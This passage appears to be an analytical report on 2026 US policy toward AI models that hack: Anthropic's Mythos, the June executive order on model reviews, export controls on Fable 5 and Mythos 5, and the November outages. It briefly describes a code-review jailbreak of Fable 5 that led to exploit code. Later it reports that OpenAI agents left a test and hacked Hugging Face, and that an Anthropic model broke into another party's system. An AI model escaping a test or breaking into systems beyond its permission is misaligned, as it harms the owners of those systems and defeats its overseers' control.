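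The Defense Department can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems, but it can't stop its contractors from dealing with the company elsewhere. The lost contract was small for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May. Former defense officials and others warned Congress that blacklisting an American company would make the country less competitive. Some House members objected on security grounds. Rep. Whitesides's office said in a statement that the administration's handling of partnerships with companies had damaged both cybersecurity and the military's use of AI.

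### Mythos reaches the NSA before CISA

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 to about 50 partners through a program called Project Glasswing. The company withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. The partners mainly used the model to look for flaws in their own networks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in mid-April. Both sides wanted to keep the company's dispute with the Pentagon from affecting its dealings with the rest of the government, according to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026).

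Days later Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the main civilian cyber agency did not have the model, although the NSA, part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, was using it. The claim about CISA came from two unnamed sources, and CISA and Anthropic declined to comment. It was consistent with an Anthropic official's earlier statement that the company had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, since a briefing did not give the agency access. Axios described the turmoil and cuts at CISA but said it was unclear whether they had slowed the agency down. Axios was right to be cautious, because Cairncross was still negotiating access for civilian agencies in general and Treasury was also trying to get it.

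### The closed briefing of May 13

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The committee's members received a private briefing on May 13, and CyberScoop published *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* the same day. It is unclear whether Starks or a colleague wrote the CyberScoop story, so its reporting can't be attributed to him.

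| Where CyberScoop got it | What it reported |
|---|---|
| A committee aide who attended, unnamed | Anthropic gave a live demonstration of Mythos finding and reasoning through software flaws; civilian defenders needed access to the best American models |
| A second attendee, unnamed | Members asked whether the government was using Mythos, where CISA stood and what the supply-chain designation had changed; they also wanted to preserve the US lead in computing power |
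| Ogles | He planned a subcommittee hearing related to Mythos and had missed the briefing |
| Thompson, and the office of Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's top Democrat | Both members had missed it too; Ramirez was due to hear about it from staff |
| The Hill | Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra led the briefing for Anthropic |
| The Washington Post | Officials were fighting over who should test AI models |

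No lawmaker named in the story described the briefing first-hand. The account of it comes from two anonymous people, and CyberScoop added the aide's comments, including those about the demonstration, in an update that day. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* carried the same words from the aide, so it doesn't independently confirm the demonstration. It added that members had discussed water systems and other infrastructure operators with little money for security.

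CyberScoop wrote that CISA "reportedly" wasn't using Mythos and that the NSA was. Government Executive made the slightly weaker claim that CISA "reportedly" lacked "full access". Neither story names an official who confirmed this or says how Anthropic answered the members' questions about CISA. The briefing showed that Congress was worried about what Axios had found, but it added little evidence that Axios was right. The evidence that the NSA was using Mythos was stronger, because Government Executive had its own sources and Senator Warner had told Politico that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had briefed him on the model.

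The Defense Department said it was using Anthropic's Mythos to find vulnerabilities, even though it had designated the company a security risk. This position was awkward but tenable, since Trump had allowed time to phase out Anthropic's products, and searching code for flaws requires less trust in a supplier than running a weapon does.

### The hearing that followed

The subcommittee held its hearing on June 4. Starks had reported the date and witnesses a week earlier in CyberScoop's *House panel poised to hold hearing centered on AI impact on cyber*, which described itself as the first report of the details. The House Homeland Security Committee's *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2026) then repeated the Ogles statement that Starks had quoted and told readers to "read more in CyberScoop via Tim Starks." The committee had probably given him the news early, a common arrangement that gives the reporter an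 exclusive and the committee publicity.

The hearing was broader than the one on Mythos that Ogles had described in May. The witnesses came from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group for leading AI developers), the security company Corridor and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Anthropic sent nobody, although Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, had testified at a joint hearing in December 2025. Ramirez (2026), in *Hearing Statement of Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Protection Subcommittee Ranking Member Delia Ramirez*, said that models like Mythos had made even the president admit there were security risks.

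Starks placed the hearing among several responses in Congress to AI models that can find flaws. Lawmakers had written to Cairncross in May asking for a plan to handle a possible surge in discovered flaws. In a letter to him that month, Rep. Latta's office said agencies had to recognize important new AI abilities and respond to them quickly. The letter also noted reports that the White House had opposed Anthropic's proposal to give more organizations access to Mythos. Starks also expected members to ask about an AI executive order that the administration had just postponed. Trump signed one on June 2, two days before the hearing.

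## Voluntary model reviews, the Anthropic restrictions and the November outages, June to December 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary process for AI developers to show the government their strongest hacking models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models. Starks reported on how Congress reacted to that decision. In the autumn, he covered several appearances by Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, who defended the voluntary approach.

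### How the June order works

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, Trump gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a review with these steps:

1. Agencies write classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the director of CISA and others.
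3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it has chosen together with the government, so that they can start securing critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, who get the model before the public does. The order sets no length for this early access, so a developer that followed every step might wait well over a month before selling a model to the public.

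Biden's 2023 order set its threshold by the computing power used to train a model. Trump's order uses the model's hacking ability, a measure closer to the danger but harder to apply. Ferren and Nguyen, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, evaluated Trump's order in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* soon after he signed it. Nguyen pointed out that a model can look unremarkable when tested alone but become a powerful hacking tool when connected to other software. A narrow definition would miss dangerous systems, and a broad one would overwhelm the few people able to test them.

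Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." That wording applies only to the section on model reviews, and a later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Lawyers at the firm Skadden noted that the order has no penalties for developers that do not take part, but that those developers might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

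The order's other main measure was a vulnerability clearinghouse, which the Treasury Department had 30 days to form with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily, is supposed to keep different groups from scanning the same software without coordination, confirm reported flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. CISA also had 30 days to issue directives to civilian agencies, and it issued new patching deadlines on June 10, well within that time. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

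Ferren thought the Treasury might have received its leading role because it was one of the few places with enough staff left. He also doubted that finding more flaws would solve much by itself. Defenders often find flaws easily enough, he wrote, but struggle to patch them consistently, especially at school districts and water plants.

### The version Trump pulled in May

The White House had planned to issue the order in late May but abruptly postponed the signing after inviting top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Politico published a leaked draft on May 22. The signed text is nearly identical to that draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

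The important change was the length of the government's access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ferren wrote that the administration withdrew the draft over concerns that a 90-day review would hurt American companies competing with China. The final version also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department was running a much harsher kind of model review.

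### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic had shared the first Mythos model in April.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

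Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

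Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on June 30. The jailbreak came from a report by Amazon researchers, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that. The company said it had since tested eight other models, some much weaker, and that all could write the same demonstration. If so, the report showed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but did not show that it gave attackers anything new. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

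The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 it allowed "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5 again, according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that about 100 organizations regained access. The controls had disrupted the government's own NSA, which had been using Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and both models returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune.

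Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refused more harmless requests. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and join the Treasury's clearinghouse. Anthropic was already doing some of this. But much of it was what the June 2 order had only invited developers to do, and Anthropic made the promises while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department had dropped a "licence requirement" in return for security commitments.

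After talking with officials, OpenAI said on June 26 that it would at first limit three of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. It added that it didn't want government reviews of access to become the long-term default.

### Lawmakers wait for an explanation

Starks gathered reactions from Congress on June 16, four days after the directive, for his CyberScoop story *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*.

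Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, called the action "pretty extreme" and said he had not seen a full justification. He said he was "a little skeptical because of their otherwise announced antipathy to this company," referring to the dispute that had led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Warner had raised the same suspicion in an earlier statement to CyberScoop, adding that the administration had often been willing to weaken export controls elsewhere.

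Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking ability as a national security issue, but that its response should not "unintentionally disadvantage" American companies, allies or the people defending infrastructure. He avoided saying whether this order had done so. It already had, at least for a while, because Glasswing's defenders had lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

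Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, was much blunter, saying the administration had no coherent plan and had "adopted an ad hoc approach", with political appointees making decisions that belonged to experts. There is good evidence that the approach was ad hoc. Trump had signed a framework for reviewing models on June 2, but its tests weren't due until August, and Commerce used a separate power in the meantime. Thompson's claim about who made the decision is harder to check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the directive.

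Two Republicans took no position. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, told Starks he had nothing to say. Mike Rounds, who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, said he hadn't been briefed on the reasoning and would "withhold judgment" until he was. His position was sensible given what was publicly known that day. It is also telling that the subcommittee's chairman still hadn't been briefed four days later.

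### What the security professionals objected to

In the same story, Starks wrote that the administration acted on concerns that "a large number of cybersecurity professionals have dismissed as ill-founded." He rarely makes such claims in his own voice, so this one is worth checking.

He was right about the number. An open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls had 126 signatures when SC Media counted them, including those of at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the security company Corridor, led the effort. The signatories were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and many worked for companies that could use the models.

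"Dismissed as ill-founded" fairly describes the experts' view of the jailbreak. They argued that it only let people review code for flaws, that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same, and that this kind of work shouldn't count as an attack. But they did not dismiss the models' hacking ability, calling Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, though "not uniquely good". iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* made the same distinction. Readers could easily take Starks's sentence to mean that the experts saw nothing to worry about.

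The signatories also had little information beyond Anthropic's account. They described the jailbreak as code review, but Anthropic later disclosed that the model had written code to exploit one flaw, which made that description look slightly too generous.

The letter's critics were not defending the government. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the controls, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, said the letter contradicted itself. He also pointed out that most defenders would not get Mythos anyway, because only Glasswing members could use it.

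### Cairncross on time, old problems and regulation

At the Billington summit on September 10, Cairncross, one of the two officials who received the letter, gave a reason for slowing the spread of such models. Starks quoted him as saying that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". Cairncross called the race with adversaries "exponential", meaning that a country that fell behind would find it very hard to catch up.

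It is uncertain how much time they were gaining. According to the open letter, the best freely available Chinese models were only months behind the American ones. Two days before the speech, American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying US models through distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger one's answers. A delay of a few months is useful only if defenders patch their systems in that time, and Ferren had expected the patching to go badly.

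Cairncross said the old flaws that AI was exposing had been "latent in this space for decades" because basic security got too little money and attention. An FBI official, Jason Bilnoski, agreed that the remedies weren't new. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned the audience that they might one day have to explain to their families why they hadn't done enough.

This is a reasonable account of software flaws, and Cairncross limited it to finding vulnerabilities and writing code. It applies less well to AI agents that break into systems on their own. In July, OpenAI agents had left a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the week of the speech, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models breaking into someone else's system. Such agents are a new problem, though better password habits would help against them.

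On September 29 Cairncross told an event held by USTelecom, a trade group, that the effort to get AI models to infrastructure operators was "functioning well." He said "the Mythos moment" in the spring had "crystallized" the administration's work, and that companies also needed incentives to replace old, unsupported equipment. Jonathan Spalter, who runs USTelecom and interviewed him at the event, said AI in infrastructure had improved "to a stunning degree." Starks's story gives no figure to support Spalter's claim, no count of the operators using the models, and no measure of whether those operators were safer.

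Cairncross went from there to a White House lunch where Trump and AI executives were due to discuss regulation. Two days later, at a Washington Post event, he argued against heavy regulation, saying that once government gets directly involved, it tends "to want to adjust the dials directly", which is difficult to reverse. He preferred cooperation, such as testing models and their safeguards at NIST's AI center. According to Starks, he said engineering work on tracking AI systems had grown tenfold since the Hugging Face attack.

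The June controls could support either side of this argument. The administration turned off a commercial model by letter, with no law or published standard written for the purpose, and reversed itself in under three weeks. Cairncross could cite the episode as proof of his point about officials adjusting the dials, and Thompson could cite it as a reason for Congress to specify when they may do so.

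### CISA and the White House task force

On October 1, Cairncross mentioned CISA as a partner in a pilot program with the Defense Department, as well as another pilot for rural hospitals. Geller reported on November 2 that the White House's AI task force had promised to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, but that CISA had been missing from public discussion of the task force's work. That absence is harder to explain because the June order had given the agency a say in the model reviews and the clearinghouse.

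The group appears to be the White House Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Starks's November stories contain no official explanation of CISA's absence. The closest is a response from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin on November 18, when lawmakers from both parties pressed him about the agency's staff cuts. Mullin said CISA could still do its job "because of new technology that has come in." He didn't say what the technology was or address the task force.

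### Did patches cause the November outages?

Lawmakers had reason to ask about CISA that day because major systems had failed between November 12 and 17 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Workday, Chase, United Airlines, the NSA and Apple, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The FAA halted flights across the country. Other banks also had trouble, and many people on social media discussed the possibility of a coordinated attack.

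The headline of the story by Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, is firmer than the story beneath it. In the text he described a "growing sense" that the rush to patch was "a contributing factor." The people he quoted went different distances:

- Warner said AI was finding flaws so fast that companies had to patch many systems "often all at once", and that this strained them.
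- Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it was "possible" that faster patching would cause more outages, but that the patching was vital.
- Clayton said that systems needed patching and upgrading more often because of advances in computing. He did not say that AI had found the flaws, and he called the outages unrelated.
- James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, replied that they were "not coincidences", because everyone was "frantically patching systems."

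Clayton and Walkinshaw could both be right. Separate companies can make separate mistakes while all of them are under the same pressure.

The evidence linking botched patches to the outages is strongest for the NSA and the banks. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reported that a spokesperson for Warner said the patches were linked to the failure of an internal NSA system and to the banking outages. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. Starks and Forlini both cited that report, as did Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026), so their three stories are not three separate confirmations. Warner's office may also have learned of the link from those briefings to Congress.

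There is also circumstantial support. Bank of America, one of the banks that had trouble, had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Mythos, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A security executive told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

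There is little evidence that the other outages were caused by patches for flaws found by AI. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists a network upgrade, a router and a software release among the official explanations. A company can upgrade a network for reasons unrelated to security. To establish the link for any one outage, an investigator would need to identify the patch, show that it caused the failure and show that AI had found the flaw it fixed. None of the people Starks quoted did this for any outage, and Reuters wrote that the causes "remain unclear."

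Officials were more definite that hackers weren't responsible. Clayton, Mullin and Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, all said there was no evidence that a malicious attack caused the outages. They had also seen no sign of adversaries taking advantage while companies installed patches.

If rushed patching was a major cause, CISA's approach of sorting flaws by urgency looks better than fixing everything at once. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%, according to the security firm VulnCheck. But defenders can't know in advance which flaws attackers will use. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini he expected the disruption to peak and then decline as companies fixed the underlying problems. He compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which annoys drivers but is better than letting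 the bridge collapse.

### A new national cyber director, and December

Cairncross left the week of the outage hearing, and Starks didn't report why in his story on the nomination of her successor, Davies. Starks reported that the White House announced Davies as acting director on Thursday, November 19, and that by Monday an official was citing "overwhelming support" from industry and government as the reason to nominate her. Davies is a senior adviser in the office while she waits for the Senate to act on her nomination.

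As acting director, Clayton now runs the intelligence agencies' coordinating office, the AI task force and the White House cyber office. This could help them work together, but it leaves one person with three demanding jobs. Bill Pulte, on loan from the agency that regulates housing finance, temporarily held the intelligence post from June to August. Holds on LoSapio's nomination may leave CISA without a permanent director until 2027.

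As of December 5, CyberScoop's author page for Starks listed five stories newer than the one on Davies, none about AI policy. One reported that hackers had got into an unclassified intelligence system, affecting the CIA and Clayton's office. On December 1, his colleague Greg Otto covered CISA's next AI guidance, on defending against software that uses AI agents to carry out attacks. Otto (2026) reported in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, and that all of them described familiar attacks that now move faster.
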